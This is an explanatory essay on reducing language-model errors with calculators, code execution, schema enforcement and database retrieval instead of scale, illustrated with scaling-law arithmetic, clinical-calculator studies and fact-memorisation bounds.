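# Tools, retrieval and proof checkers as ways to reduce AI errors without a larger model

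## How slowly error falls with scale, and what an external check can change

Large language models, which write text by predicting one small piece, or token, at a time, get sums, dates and dosages wrong and write proofs with steps that do not follow. The usual remedy has been scale, meaning more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), more training text and more computation. Another remedy is to leave the model unchanged and connect it to a calculator, a program that runs code, a database, or a proof checker, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the stated rules. Many of these tools almost never make mistakes at their narrow tasks. Whether they can bring particular kinds of error close to zero for a model of any size depends on how fast error falls as a model grows and how it changes when a tool takes over part of the work.

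### The power law

During training, developers track a model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token of real text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a power law as the model, its training data or its computation grows. If loss can stand in for error, which is a large if, the law reads

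error = A·C^(−α)

where C is the resource spent, A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line sloping down, and a small α means a shallow slope.

Suppose a developer wants the error to be k times smaller. The new resource level C′ must satisfy A·C′^(−α) = A·C^(−α)/k. The constant A cancels, which leaves (C′/C)^α = k, and therefore

C′/C = k^(1/α)

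With α = 0.1, halving the error takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources, and a tenfold cut takes 10^10 times. With α = 1/3, a tenfold cut takes 1,000 times. Engineers call a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9% success, a "nine", so the last column below shows how many times the resources must multiply to add one nine.

| Exponent α | Where it occurs | To halve the error | For one nine |
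|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Language-model loss against compute, 2020 estimate | about 1 million times | 10^20 times |
| 0.1 | The 2020 exponents, rounded up generously | 1,024 times | 10^10 times |
| 1/3 | Language-model loss above a fixed floor, 2022 estimate | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1/2 | Monte Carlo (random-sampling) simulation | 4 times | 100 times |
| 2 | Ordinary grid methods for solving equations | 1.4 times | about 3 times |

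The million in the top row also appears in real data. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that reducing the loss from 6 to 3 on one of the original OpenAI graphs required a million times the compute.

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, made the comparison with the bottom two rows. Both work in computer simulation, where researchers already consider an exponent of 1/2 poor. For language models they gave exponents of 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute, and concluded that no reasonable amount of scaling would make such models reliable enough for science. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, repeated the argument in reply to critics, saying that exponents between 0.05 and 0.10 are "unsustainable" in energy even if error keeps falling indefinitely.

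Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, partly answers the concern about energy. He argues that C in these laws is best read as logical compute, and that each unit takes fewer physical resources as chips, algorithms and systems improve. On that reading, an exponent of 0.1 means that, on a constant budget, efficiency must double ten times to halve the loss and about 33 times to cut it tenfold. That is still very slow, but halving the loss need not raise the electricity bill a thousandfold.

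### The floor

The more serious dispute concerns the 1/3 in the table. It comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, and it belongs to a slightly different formula, with a floor that no amount of resources can remove:

L = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a power law with a floor as the basic form of a scaling law, but warns that it is a local empirical model that holds over the range where it was fitted. The curve flattens as it nears the floor, so a plain power law fitted to that part will have a small exponent, even if the error above the floor is falling quickly. This may help explain how very different exponents can describe similar data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts Kaplan's exponent near 0.048 and Hoffmann's near 0.3, yet finds that the two curves have much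 the same slope between roughly 10^19 and 10^22 training operations. They diverge above that range, where the largest models now are.

Some theory also supports the steeper exponent. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) built a toy model of a network that stores more features than it has dimensions, so they overlap and interfere. In this model, the interference and the loss both shrink in inverse proportion to the network's width, and four families of openly available language models fit this prediction. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width, so an exponent of 1 in width is about 1/3 in parameters.

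Succi and colleagues accept that the loss has a floor, which they call a pedestal, but argue that it changes nothing. Let p be the floor as a share of the loss at the starting size, and let N be the factor by which size has grown. The loss, as a share of its starting value, is then p + (1 − p)·N^(−1/3). The second term dominates only while N is well below ((1 − p)/p)^3. At N = 10^6, that requires a floor of under about 1%. Real losses have fallen by only about half an order of magnitude over several orders of magnitude of growth, so Succi and colleagues infer that the real floor is well above 1%.

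With p = 5% and N = 10^6, the loss is 5.95% of its starting value, of which 5% is the floor and 0.95% lies above it. Making the model another thousand times larger cuts the part above the floor tenfold, to about 0.1%, but the total falls only to 5.1%. Measured on the total, the exponent at the start of that step was about 0.05, as Succi and colleagues claim.

Whether this settles the matter depends on what the error floor consists of. Part of it is surely the unpredictability of text. After "she walked into the", a dozen words are acceptable, and a model that gives them the wrong probabilities harms nobody. A question with one right answer, such as the product of two numbers, need not have such a floor. To the extent that the floor is harmless, only the error above it matters, and each nine (a tenfold cut in that error) takes closer to a thousand times the resources than ten billion times.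 Three nines would still take a billion times the resources.

Succi and colleagues also have an argument for why the exponents should be small. It treats the training data as a region with d independent directions, cut into N cells of side s, so that N = s^(−d). If the model fits a straight-line approximation inside each cell, its squared error scales as s^4, which is N^(−4/d). They take this rule, α ≈ 4/d, from Sharma and Kaplan, and add that rougher data would lower the exponent further. They put d at around 100 for language models, which gives α ≈ 0.04, and conclude that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. But they introduce 4/d as a lower bound, so the exponent could be larger. Their conclusion holds only if the exponent is close to that bound, which is a further empirical claim.

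### Loss is not task error

Loss is a different quantity from the number of wrong answers a language model's users see. Coveney and Succi concede that loss is a "pseudo-metric" of quality, that its best value is not obviously zero, and that a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. They also leave out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate work before answering.

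Loss and task error are loosely connected. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, or showed only noise or no trend. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) reports that a smaller model can beat a larger one on test accuracy at the same training loss. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which loss tracks capability closely as long as the pretraining data stay the same, and *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a simple law directly from training compute to benchmark accuracy. Task scores may well be predictable under controlled conditions, but nobody can use the exponent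 for loss to calculate how many times more compute would remove nine tenths of a model's arithmetic mistakes. The true multiple could be far smaller than 10^10, and for some tasks no multiple may be enough.

Meanwhile, task scores have been rising fast through methods that the 2020 law does not cover. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Epoch AI separately estimates that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Coveney and Succi cite GPT-4.5 as a good example of diminishing returns, because it is a very large model whose size brought little benefit in mathematics and science. It scores 137.6 on the index. GPT-5, released about five months later,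 scores 150, and very likely took less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had used a smaller model and put its effort into post-training, the further training that comes after a model learns to predict text.

Index points are not failure rates, so these results can't be converted into nines of reliability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train on the results. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Progress may have accelerated less on tasks that are harder to check.

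Small improvements in reliability also matter more than they look. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently, and never corrects itself, then the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that slowing gains on short questions can hide rapid growth in the length of tasks that models can finish, because accuracy per step compounds over a task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps, and each further nine makes the task about ten times longer again.

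The experiment used a simple task. The model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common words, then one word per turn, and had to keep a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without intermediate reasoning. Larger models lasted longer, but they also made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Increasing model size alone did not fix this problem, but reasoning before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

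That large gain took a great deal of training and a long chain of written-out work. A three-line program keeps the same running total correctly for as long as it runs.

### What a check can do

An error class is a group of failures with one cause, such as wrong arithmetic, a misremembered fact or an invalid proof step. The error in the running total belongs to the arithmetic class. An external check is a procedure outside the model that computes, supplies or tests part of an answer, using fixed rules or a source of record. The three-line program is an example. This use of "check" is slightly broader than the everyday one, which covers only testing.

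A check can compute a step in the model's place. The model writes an expression, a calculator evaluates it, and the model copies the result into its answer. The model can no longer make arithmetic mistakes in that step, although it can still write the wrong expression.

An external check can supply a fact the model would otherwise have to recall. For example, a system can fetch a drug's current dosage from a hospital's formulary. The answer then depends on the formulary being right and the model reading it correctly.

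A check can also reject a wrong answer after the model has produced it, as a proof checker does with a bad proof. Unlike a tool that computes or supplies part of the answer, the check contributes nothing to it. Suppose a model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly, and a checker rejects every wrong answer and passes every right one. The user still receives 96 right answers, but gets 4 blanks instead of 4 errors. A checker that is merely sound never accepts a wrong answer but may refuse right ones, and each right answer it refuses becomes another blank.

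Abstaining can be very valuable. If a system leaves a dosage blank instead of giving a wrong one, the nurse asks a pharmacist. But when a system has to act at once, a blank may be another kind of failure.

A checker can reject a wrong answer, but something else has to produce a right one, usually the same model trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − q)^n. With q = 60% and five attempts, that is about 1%. If a theorem is beyond the model's reach, q = 0 and the chance of failure stays at 100% however many times the model tries. The 1% is also optimistic, because repeated attempts by one model tend to fail in the same way. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, each retry adds another chance that it will accept one.

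### A formula for one error class

For a single error class, the effect of a check comes down to this:

new error = (1 − c)·e + c·r

Here e is the error rate of the unaided model. Coverage, c, is the share of relevant cases in which the system uses the check. Residual error, r, is the error rate in the cases where it does. These errors occur when the model gives the check the wrong inputs or misreads its output, or when the check itself is faulty.

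If e = 4%, c = 0.98 and r = 0.1%, the 2% of cases that miss the check contribute 0.02 × 4% = 0.08% to the error rate, and the other 98% contribute 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.098%. The total is about 0.18%, which is roughly 22 times lower than 4%, or a little over one extra nine of reliability.

For a check that only rejects answers, "error" has to mean wrong answers that reach the user. In the same example, if there are no retries and the check refuses no right answers, the system abstains in about 3.8% of cases and still gives right answers in 96%. A check that computes or supplies an answer turns most of that 3.8% into right answers. The formula gives an error rate of 0.18% for both kinds of check, so anyone quoting such a figure should say which kind produced it.

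Coverage limits how much a check can reduce error. Even a perfect check (r = 0) leaves an error of (1 − c)·e, so gaining one nine requires coverage of at least 90%, and gaining two requires at least 99%. If c drops to 0.8 in the example, the error is 0.88%, and most of the benefit is lost and can't be recovered by improving the calculator.

The formula also assumes that use of the tool does not depend on how hard the case is, because it applies the average error e to the cases that skip the check. If the model tends to skip the check on confusing questions, and gets 20% of the skipped questions wrong, they contribute 0.4% and the total error rises to about 0.5%, nearly three times the figure above. If the model instead answers easy sums from memory and sends hard ones to the calculator, the formula overestimates the error. Where the skipped and checked cases differ, the e in the first term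 should be the error rate among the skipped cases. Real tasks also mix several error classes, each with its own e, c and r.

The unaided error e can depend on the size of the model. Coverage can too if the model decides when to call the tool, because it has to notice which questions need one. If the surrounding software runs the check on every answer, coverage doesn't depend on model size. Part of the residual error comes from the check itself, such as a bug in the calculator or a wrong entry in the database, and is the same for every model. The rest comes from how the model handles inputs and outputs, and may vary with model size.

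How much a tool reduces a small model's errors depends on how reliably the model uses it. Suppose a small model errs 20% of the time without a tool and a large one 4%. If both call the tool in 98% of cases and err in 0.1% of those, their overall error rates fall to 0.5% and 0.18%. If they called it in every case, both rates would be 0.1%. But if the small model calls the tool in only 80% of cases and mishandles it in 1% of those, its error rate is 4.8%, worse than the large model's without a tool.

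## Calculators, code execution and other exact computation

A language model produces only text, so it cannot operate a calculator by itself. A second program, called a harness, must find the model's request in the text, run it, and add the result to the model's input. The procedure is the same whether the request is for one multiplication or a hundred lines of code.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a nurse asks how much of a drug to give a 20 kg child at a dose of 15 mg per kilogram of body weight.

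1. The model reads the question and writes the expression 15 × 20 between markers that stand for "calculate this".
2. The harness pauses the model, extracts the expression and passes it to an interpreter, a program that executes code.
3. The interpreter returns 300.
4. The harness inserts 300 into the text after the request.
5. The model carries on from there and writes that the dose is 300 mg.

An ordinary program does the multiplication in step 3, so the model's skill at arithmetic doesn't matter there. The model still has to get steps 1 and 5 right. If the child's chart also gives the weight as 44 pounds, and the model writes 15 × 44, the interpreter multiplies correctly and returns 660, which is 2.2 times the right dose.

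A working interpreter correctly evaluates the expression it is given, but the model can still write the wrong expression for the question or miscopy the result into its answer.

An interpreter computes values under its own rules. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, because the computer stores those decimals in binary and has to round them. That error is too small to harm a patient. But Python's basic logarithm function uses the natural base, so a model that calls it for a base-10 formula gets a logarithm about 2.3 times the correct one, with no warning. A program that crashes is less dangerous, because the harness can return the error message and the model can try again.

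In 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided language models, which write their reasoning as a short Python program that an interpreter runs to compute the final answer. In 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues built Toolformer, a model that learned where in a text to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools.

### How far models get unaided

Calculators would add little if large models could do arithmetic reliably without them. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) measured how large problems can get before a model makes its first mistake. For a given model, prompt and type of problem, he defines the zero-error horizon as the largest n for which the model answers every problem of size n or less correctly. The size of a multiplication problem is the larger of its two factors, so a horizon of 126 means that the model got all 15,876 products up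 to 126 × 126 right.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, had that horizon when the prompt asked for the integer alone. It gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. On other tasks the horizon was much shorter. When asked whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones, GPT-5.2 was reliable up to four characters and failed on 11000. It could reliably judge whether brackets balance in strings of up to ten characters, but not eleven. In Sato's informal trials, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering also often got the bracket task wrong.

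A more useful result for comparing tools with scale comes from the same paper's tests of seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, on every product up to 99 × 99.

| Parameters | Zero-error horizon | Wrong answers out of 9,801 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 4,412 |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 2,360 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 2,032 |
| 7 billion | 22 | 668 |
| 14 billion | 26 | 287 |
| 32 billion | 33 | 140 |
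| 72 billion | 42 | 141 |

From the smallest model to the 32-billion-parameter one, size grew by a factor of 64 and mistakes fell by a factor of about 32. If mistakes follow a power law in parameter count over this range, the exponent is about 0.8, far larger than any estimate for loss. Scaling up therefore improves arithmetic quickly, but the 72-billion-parameter model made one more mistake than the 32-billion one, and a pocket calculator answers all 9,801 problems correctly.

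The kind of mistake also changed with model size. The smallest model answered 2 for 1 × 1. Of the largest model's mistakes, 90% were off by a multiple of ten, up to a hundred, as a person's answer might be after forgetting a carry. Sato takes this, along with other evidence, as a sign that small models mostly recall products from their training text, while larger ones follow something like long multiplication. The larger models' method is much more reliable, but it still produces errors.

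Sato grants that a model with a calculator may have an infinite horizon for multiplication, but he doesn't consider this conclusive, because the model still has to decide to call the calculator. It may work out a small product itself and get it wrong, or skip the call in a long problem to save space. It may also mishandle the calculator's result. The first two are failures of coverage, and the third is part of the residual error.

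The model's horizon changes with the wording of the request, so a fixed rule, such as letting the model do products below 20 itself and sending the rest to the calculator, can't reliably fix coverage. Across five wordings of the same request, the horizon ranged from 26 to 43 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 9 to 15 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Sending every product to the calculator is safer, but the harness can only enforce that where it can recognise a product, and it often can't in free-form reasoning.

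### Calculation errors and planning errors

Most problems are not stated as arithmetic expressions, so a model can fail by choosing the wrong calculation as well as by doing the arithmetic wrong. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, studied both kinds of failure with Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 99, 11, 46 and 48 can make 44 as (99 − 11)/(48 − 46). A program can check any answer.

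In the first experiment, a model trained on worked examples without a calculator made both calculation and planning errors. Calculation errors, in which a line of working is arithmetically false, were frequent on problems with three numbers and on those with four. Planning errors, in which the final expression misses the target, were substantially more common with four numbers than with three.

A simple model shows why this limits the calculator. Let p be the chance that the plan is wrong, and a the chance of an arithmetic mistake when the plan is right. The unaided model succeeds with probability (1 − p)(1 − a). A perfect calculator, used every time, removes a and leaves

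success = 1 − p

Suppose the arithmetic error rate a is 20%. On easy problems, with a reasoning error rate p of 5%, a calculator raises success from 76% to 95% and cuts failures almost fivefold. On hard problems, with p = 40%, the same calculator raises success from 48% to 60%, and more than three quarters of the failures remain. These figures also assume that p stays the same when the model gains a tool, but models can make new reasoning errors when they write code.

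Xu and Wang then gave the model a calculator. They rewrote the training examples to include calls, and the harness ran each call live during training and testing. On 1,024 new puzzles, first-attempt success rose from 26.4% to 35.8%. They also trained both versions further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. With equal training, the version without a calculator reached 50.6% and the version with one 56.6%. The calculator version reached 66.0% with a different reinforcement learning method.

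The calculator added between 6 and 10 percentage points, while further training without any tool added 24. The 9.4 points from the first comparison may overstate the calculator's effect, because the calculator version also learned from better examples. Where an original example contained a mistake, Xu and Wang had replaced the rest of the example with reasoning that reached the right answer.

Even with exact arithmetic available throughout, the best system failed on a third of its first attempts. Given sixteen attempts at each puzzle, it solved 76.6%. For the other 23.4%, none of the sixteen answers was right, so a checker could not have selected a correct one.

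On the puzzle above, the model trained by reinforcement failed all sixteen attempts without a calculator. In the failed attempt that Xu and Wang print, nearly every line of arithmetic is correct, and the one slip (−5 + 11 = −4) does not affect the outcome. The model keeps subtracting 46 or 48 from 99 without success, then submits an expression equal to 86. The model with a calculator succeeded in four of sixteen attempts. In the one they print, it finds the two subtractions and does the division correctly before calling the calculator to confirm that the result is 44. This is a sensible use of the calculator, but the answer came mostly from the model's plan.

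### Clinical calculators

Doctors use calculators for medicine's hundreds of fixed formulas, such as those for kidney function, risk of death and drug conversion. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Goodell and colleagues gave language models calculators built for particular clinical tasks. Ahn (2026) reports the results in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*

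| System | Wrong without tools | Wrong with task-specific calculators | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Llama models | 88% | 16% | 5.5 times |
| Based on GPT models | 64% | 4.8% | 13 times |

With the same calculators, the GPT-based system gained a little over one nine, meaning its error rate fell slightly more than tenfold. The Llama-based system gained less, but with calculators it did far better than the GPT-based system without them. In this narrow sense, the calculators mattered more than the choice of model. The choice of model still mattered, since the Llama-based system was wrong about 1.4 times as often as the GPT-based one without calculators and 3.3 times as often with them.

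Task-specific calculators also beat a general code interpreter, according to Ahn's summary. This is to be expected. To work out a clinical score, a model has to know the formula, find the right values in the patient's notes, and do the arithmetic. An interpreter takes over only the arithmetic. A dedicated calculator also contains the formula, so the model only has to choose the calculator and enter the right values from the notes.

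Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, tried to measure the three parts separately. MedCalc-Bench is a test in which a model reads a patient's notes and computes one of 55 clinical scores. He added the relevant formula to the prompt and changed nothing else. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, went from 51.9% to 81.5% correct on 1,100 questions, and GLM-4.7, a related model, went from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275.

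From these and later runs he attributes about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling the formula, 5 to 13 points to arithmetic, and 3 to 5 points to finding the right values. The split is rough. Both models had access to Python, and he suspects that GLM-4.6V used it without being told to, in which case it had already avoided some arithmetic errors before he started measuring. The order still seems plausible, and it would explain why an interpreter alone helps less than hoped on such tasks.

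He then gave the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong, with formulas and some extra guidance, to a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and tools. It solved 140. The combined score is 94.7% if the stronger model would also have solved everything GLM-4.6V solved, which he assumed but did not test. He attributed 29 of the remaining 58 failures to the model and 19 to faults in the benchmark, and could not determine the cause of the other 10.

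The benchmark's faults matter more here than the score. Krohn-Grimberghe compared the official code for all 55 calculators with its clinical sources and found more than 20 errors. One calculator, which adds up points for a patient's other illnesses, contained the misspelt variable name "liver_diease", so it silently gave no points for liver disease to any patient who had it. A conversion for fentanyl patches used a factor of 0.13 where the current US guidance gives 2.4. He worked alone, with a good deal of help from language models, and some of his corrections only update an older formula, but an error like the misspelt variable name is easy to confirm.

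If the calculator had such a fault, GPT-5.2 and a model a hundredth its size would return the same wrong score for the same patient. Because the error is systematic, running the calculation again would give the same score and make it seem correct.

Using language models to build calculators faster can introduce errors into the calculators themselves. *AgentMD* describes a system in which language models read the abstracts of medical papers and wrote more than 2,000 risk calculators as reusable programs. Ahn reports that the system answered 87.7% of a set of risk questions correctly with these tools, against 40.9% for GPT-4. But in a sample of 100 calculators, the programs passed only 91.6% of their unit tests, which are small cases with known answers. Such a calculator does exact arithmetic, but its formula may still be wrong because a language model wrote it. However, people can inspect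 and correct a stored calculator once, whereas a model that recalls a formula from memory can get it wrong on each new question.

An answer can also be marked correct despite mistakes in the steps leading to it. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) cleaned up MedCalc-Bench and scored the choice of formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic separately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under this stricter scoring. MedCalc-Bench accepts many numerical answers within 5% of the reference, so a slightly wrong input can still produce an answer that is marked correct, even though the same mistake could cause a larger error for another patient.

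### Blocking malformed output

A harness can run only the requests it can read. In most systems, the model has to write requests in JSON, a standard text format with named fields. A schema lists the required fields and the type of value each may hold. If the model leaves out a bracket, or writes "twenty" where the schema requires a number, the request fails before any calculation begins.

Constrained decoding prevents invalid output while the model is writing. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoder sets the probability to zero for any token that cannot lead to a valid output, then picks from the rest. After a numeric field such as "weight_kg", only tokens that can begin a number remain. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) describes the result as 100% adherence to the schema "by construction".

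In theory, a fixed rule can thus eliminate malformed output for a model of any size. In practice, an output that reaches the length limit before its last bracket is still malformed, and implementations differ. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on filling in schemas from meeting transcripts. When the providers' own enforcement was switched on, the share of valid outputs rose from 86% to 96% for one model and from 77% to 87% for another, but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4.

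Output that fits a schema can still contain wrong values. Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on 5,000 questions about written text, with a schema for each answer. Most models produced valid output more than 96% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 99.97% of the time, but the best model filled in only 83.0% of the fields correctly. In one answer drawn from a meeting, the target market "15 to 35 years" became "25 to 35". The scoring is harsh, since it counts "United States" as wrong where the reference says "American", so the true error rate must be lower. The researchers also work for a company whose own model was in the test. Neither point accounts for much of the gap between valid output and correct values.

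Enforcement did almost nothing for accuracy in the meeting test. The share of correct fields moved by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, and even that mostly reflects the format. Singh and colleagues score an invalid output as zero, so a model gains simply by producing fewer of them. Dividing each accuracy by the share of valid outputs roughly removes this effect:

| Model | Correct fields among valid outputs, not enforced | Enforced |
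|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 21% |

This is a very clear example of a check that affects one type of error but not a closely related one.

Enforcing an output format can make the content of a small model's answers worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave three models with under 2 billion parameters simple puzzles involving arithmetic, logic and similar skills. In one condition the prompt only asked for JSON, and in another the decoder enforced it.

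| Output | Requested in the prompt | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | about 0% |

When the models could write freely, they solved 19.7% of the puzzles, counting right answers inside broken JSON. If enforcement had only repaired the format, the top row would have risen to 19.7%. Instead it fell slightly, and almost all the invalid outputs became valid but wrong answers. An invalid output is usually safer than a wrong answer that passes every format check, because software rejects it.

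Part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the particular schema, which had room for an answer but not for intermediate steps. On two-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. But Ray also tested one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 200 requests to schedule a meeting, which take little working out. Accuracy was 91.5% with the format specified in the prompt and 48.0% with the decoder enforcing it, though both conditions produced valid JSON every time. Nearly all the additional failures were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

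Blocking tokens that a schema forbids can spoil a good answer. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write 89,000, but the schema allows no commas. The decoder blocks the comma, and the model, now in the middle of a number it would not normally write that way, continues with another zero and ends up with 890000.

Enforcement made one of Ray's three models, SmolLM2, more accurate, because the model was so bad at producing JSON on its own. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) reports that a Gemma model scored 73% on a JSON task without constraints and between 73% and 80% with four constraint tools. The effect on accuracy seems to depend on the model, the schema and the software. Ray's largest model still lost 15 points, but it has only 3 billion parameters, and his results don't establish that a frontier model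 would lose nearly as much.

Ray's remedy, "reason free, constrain late", is to let the model solve the problem in ordinary text and only then put the answer into the required format. In a smaller trial with four models, 40.7% of answers were correct with this method, compared with 26.8% when the decoder enforced an answer-only schema from the start, and every output was valid.

None of this would catch the wrong dose, because 44 is a valid number for a field called "weight_kg" and the decoder would accept it. A developer could add a limit to the schema, but many twelve-year-olds weigh 44 kg, so any limit wide enough for all children would also allow the mistake. To catch it, the system needs this child's recorded weight.

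## Retrieval in place of memory

Retrieval means fetching a record or document at answer time and adding it to the model's input. For example, a system can only get a child's current weight right by reading it from the hospital's records. No model learned it in training, because the record is private and the number changes every few months. Retrieval can also supply facts that a model might have memorised, such as birth dates and court rulings, but how much it helps there depends partly on how much the model can memorise.

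### How many facts fit in a model

A model that answers without looking anything up relies on information stored in its parameters during training. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on this kind of memory. It defines a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, for example "Thierry de Sienne", "birthplace" and "Germany". A model has learned a set of facts if it gives the right value for every name and attribute in the set.

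The proof is a counting argument. A model with P parameters of b bits each can take at most 2^(bP) different forms. Suppose there are N people, and attribute a has V_a possible values. Multiplying the V_a together gives the number of ways to fill in one person's record, and raising that product to the power N gives the number of possible datasets. Each dataset needs its own model, because one model can't give two different answers to the same question. There must therefore be at least as many models as datasets, and taking logarithms of both numbers gives

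P ≥ (N/b) · Σ log₂(V_a)

where the sum runs over the attributes. The number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

Houliston and colleagues measured how many parameters a language model needs to memorize facts, using invented biographies with 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Specifying all four facts about a person takes about 31 bits, or 7.8 bits per fact. Earlier work that they cite found that language models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice, which would mean about 3.9 parameters per fact. They trained small models from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest that could recall 95% of the facts. Each additional fact required about 8.1 more parameters, roughly twice the number implied by the earlier work.

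The bound describes the worst case, where knowing one fact doesn't help predict another. When the researchers made members of a family share a birthplace, address and occupation, smaller models were enough.

If the rate of eight parameters per fact held for models a million times larger, which nobody has tested, a model with a trillion parameters could store over 100 billion such facts. Limited capacity alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the largest models get facts wrong. The rarity of some facts is a likelier cause. Houliston and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which even large models did poorly on facts that seldom appeared in their training text.

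Capacity is a more serious constraint for small models. The same researchers taught up to 50,000 new facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, then tested how well they chose the most plausible ending for a short passage. Memorising the facts made the models worse at this, especially the small ones, and even the larger models got worse beyond 10,000 facts. Models that learned to look up the facts in a database kept almost all of their ability, and they learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps.

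### Querying a database

Houliston and colleagues also prove that the limit does not apply to a model with access to a database. They describe a transformer, the standard design for language models, with at most eight layers. It answers the question "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?" as follows.

1. It matches the opening words against a fixed list, which identifies the attribute as "birthplace".
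2. It writes the fixed beginning of a query, "FIND birthplace FOR".
3. It copies the name from the question.
4. When the database returns "Germany", it copies the name and the value into a fixed answer sentence.

None of these steps requires knowing anything about Thierry de Sienne. The number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes, and doesn't depend on how many people are in the database or how many values an attribute can take.

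Training produced the same behaviour, but only with enough data. With fewer than about 1,000 facts, models that had a database still memorised the answers, and on a database of new people they did worse than a model that gave everyone the same answer. Beyond about 1,000 facts, they learned to write queries that also worked on new databases, and the model size needed stopped growing. The paper's 2026 conference version is titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

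The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The database must be correct and return the right value for every well-formed query. Each name must identify one person. Every question must follow a fixed template, with an opening phrase that identifies the attribute and a single question mark at the end. A question such as "How old was he when his sister moved to Siena?" fits no template, and answering it takes several lookups. The theorem also proves only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

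A model can also miscopy what it retrieves. In the paper's opening illustration, the database returns 19/05/1998 and the model answers "May 19th 1988". This is presumably a misprint, but a model that made the same mistake would give a date ten years off even though the lookup was correct.

### Models that always look facts up

When a search fails, an ordinary model with a search tool can fall back on its memorised facts without telling the user. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training models from the start to look up facts.

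Zhao and colleagues used a language model to insert a database query before each simple fact in a large collection of Wikipedia text and store the fact in a database. This produced 54.6 million facts. At the rate that Houliston and colleagues measured, memorising that many would take about 440 million parameters, while the largest model that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch has 382 million. The looked-up values did not count towards the training loss, so the models were trained to write the query and the surrounding text but not to predict the value.

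When such a model needs a fact that isn't in the database, the query fails, and the software can detect the failure. The system can then abstain instead of inventing an answer.

| Model | Biography claims supported by a source | Short facts completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 382 million parameters, ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| 382 million parameters, trained to look up | 31.9% | 58.1% |
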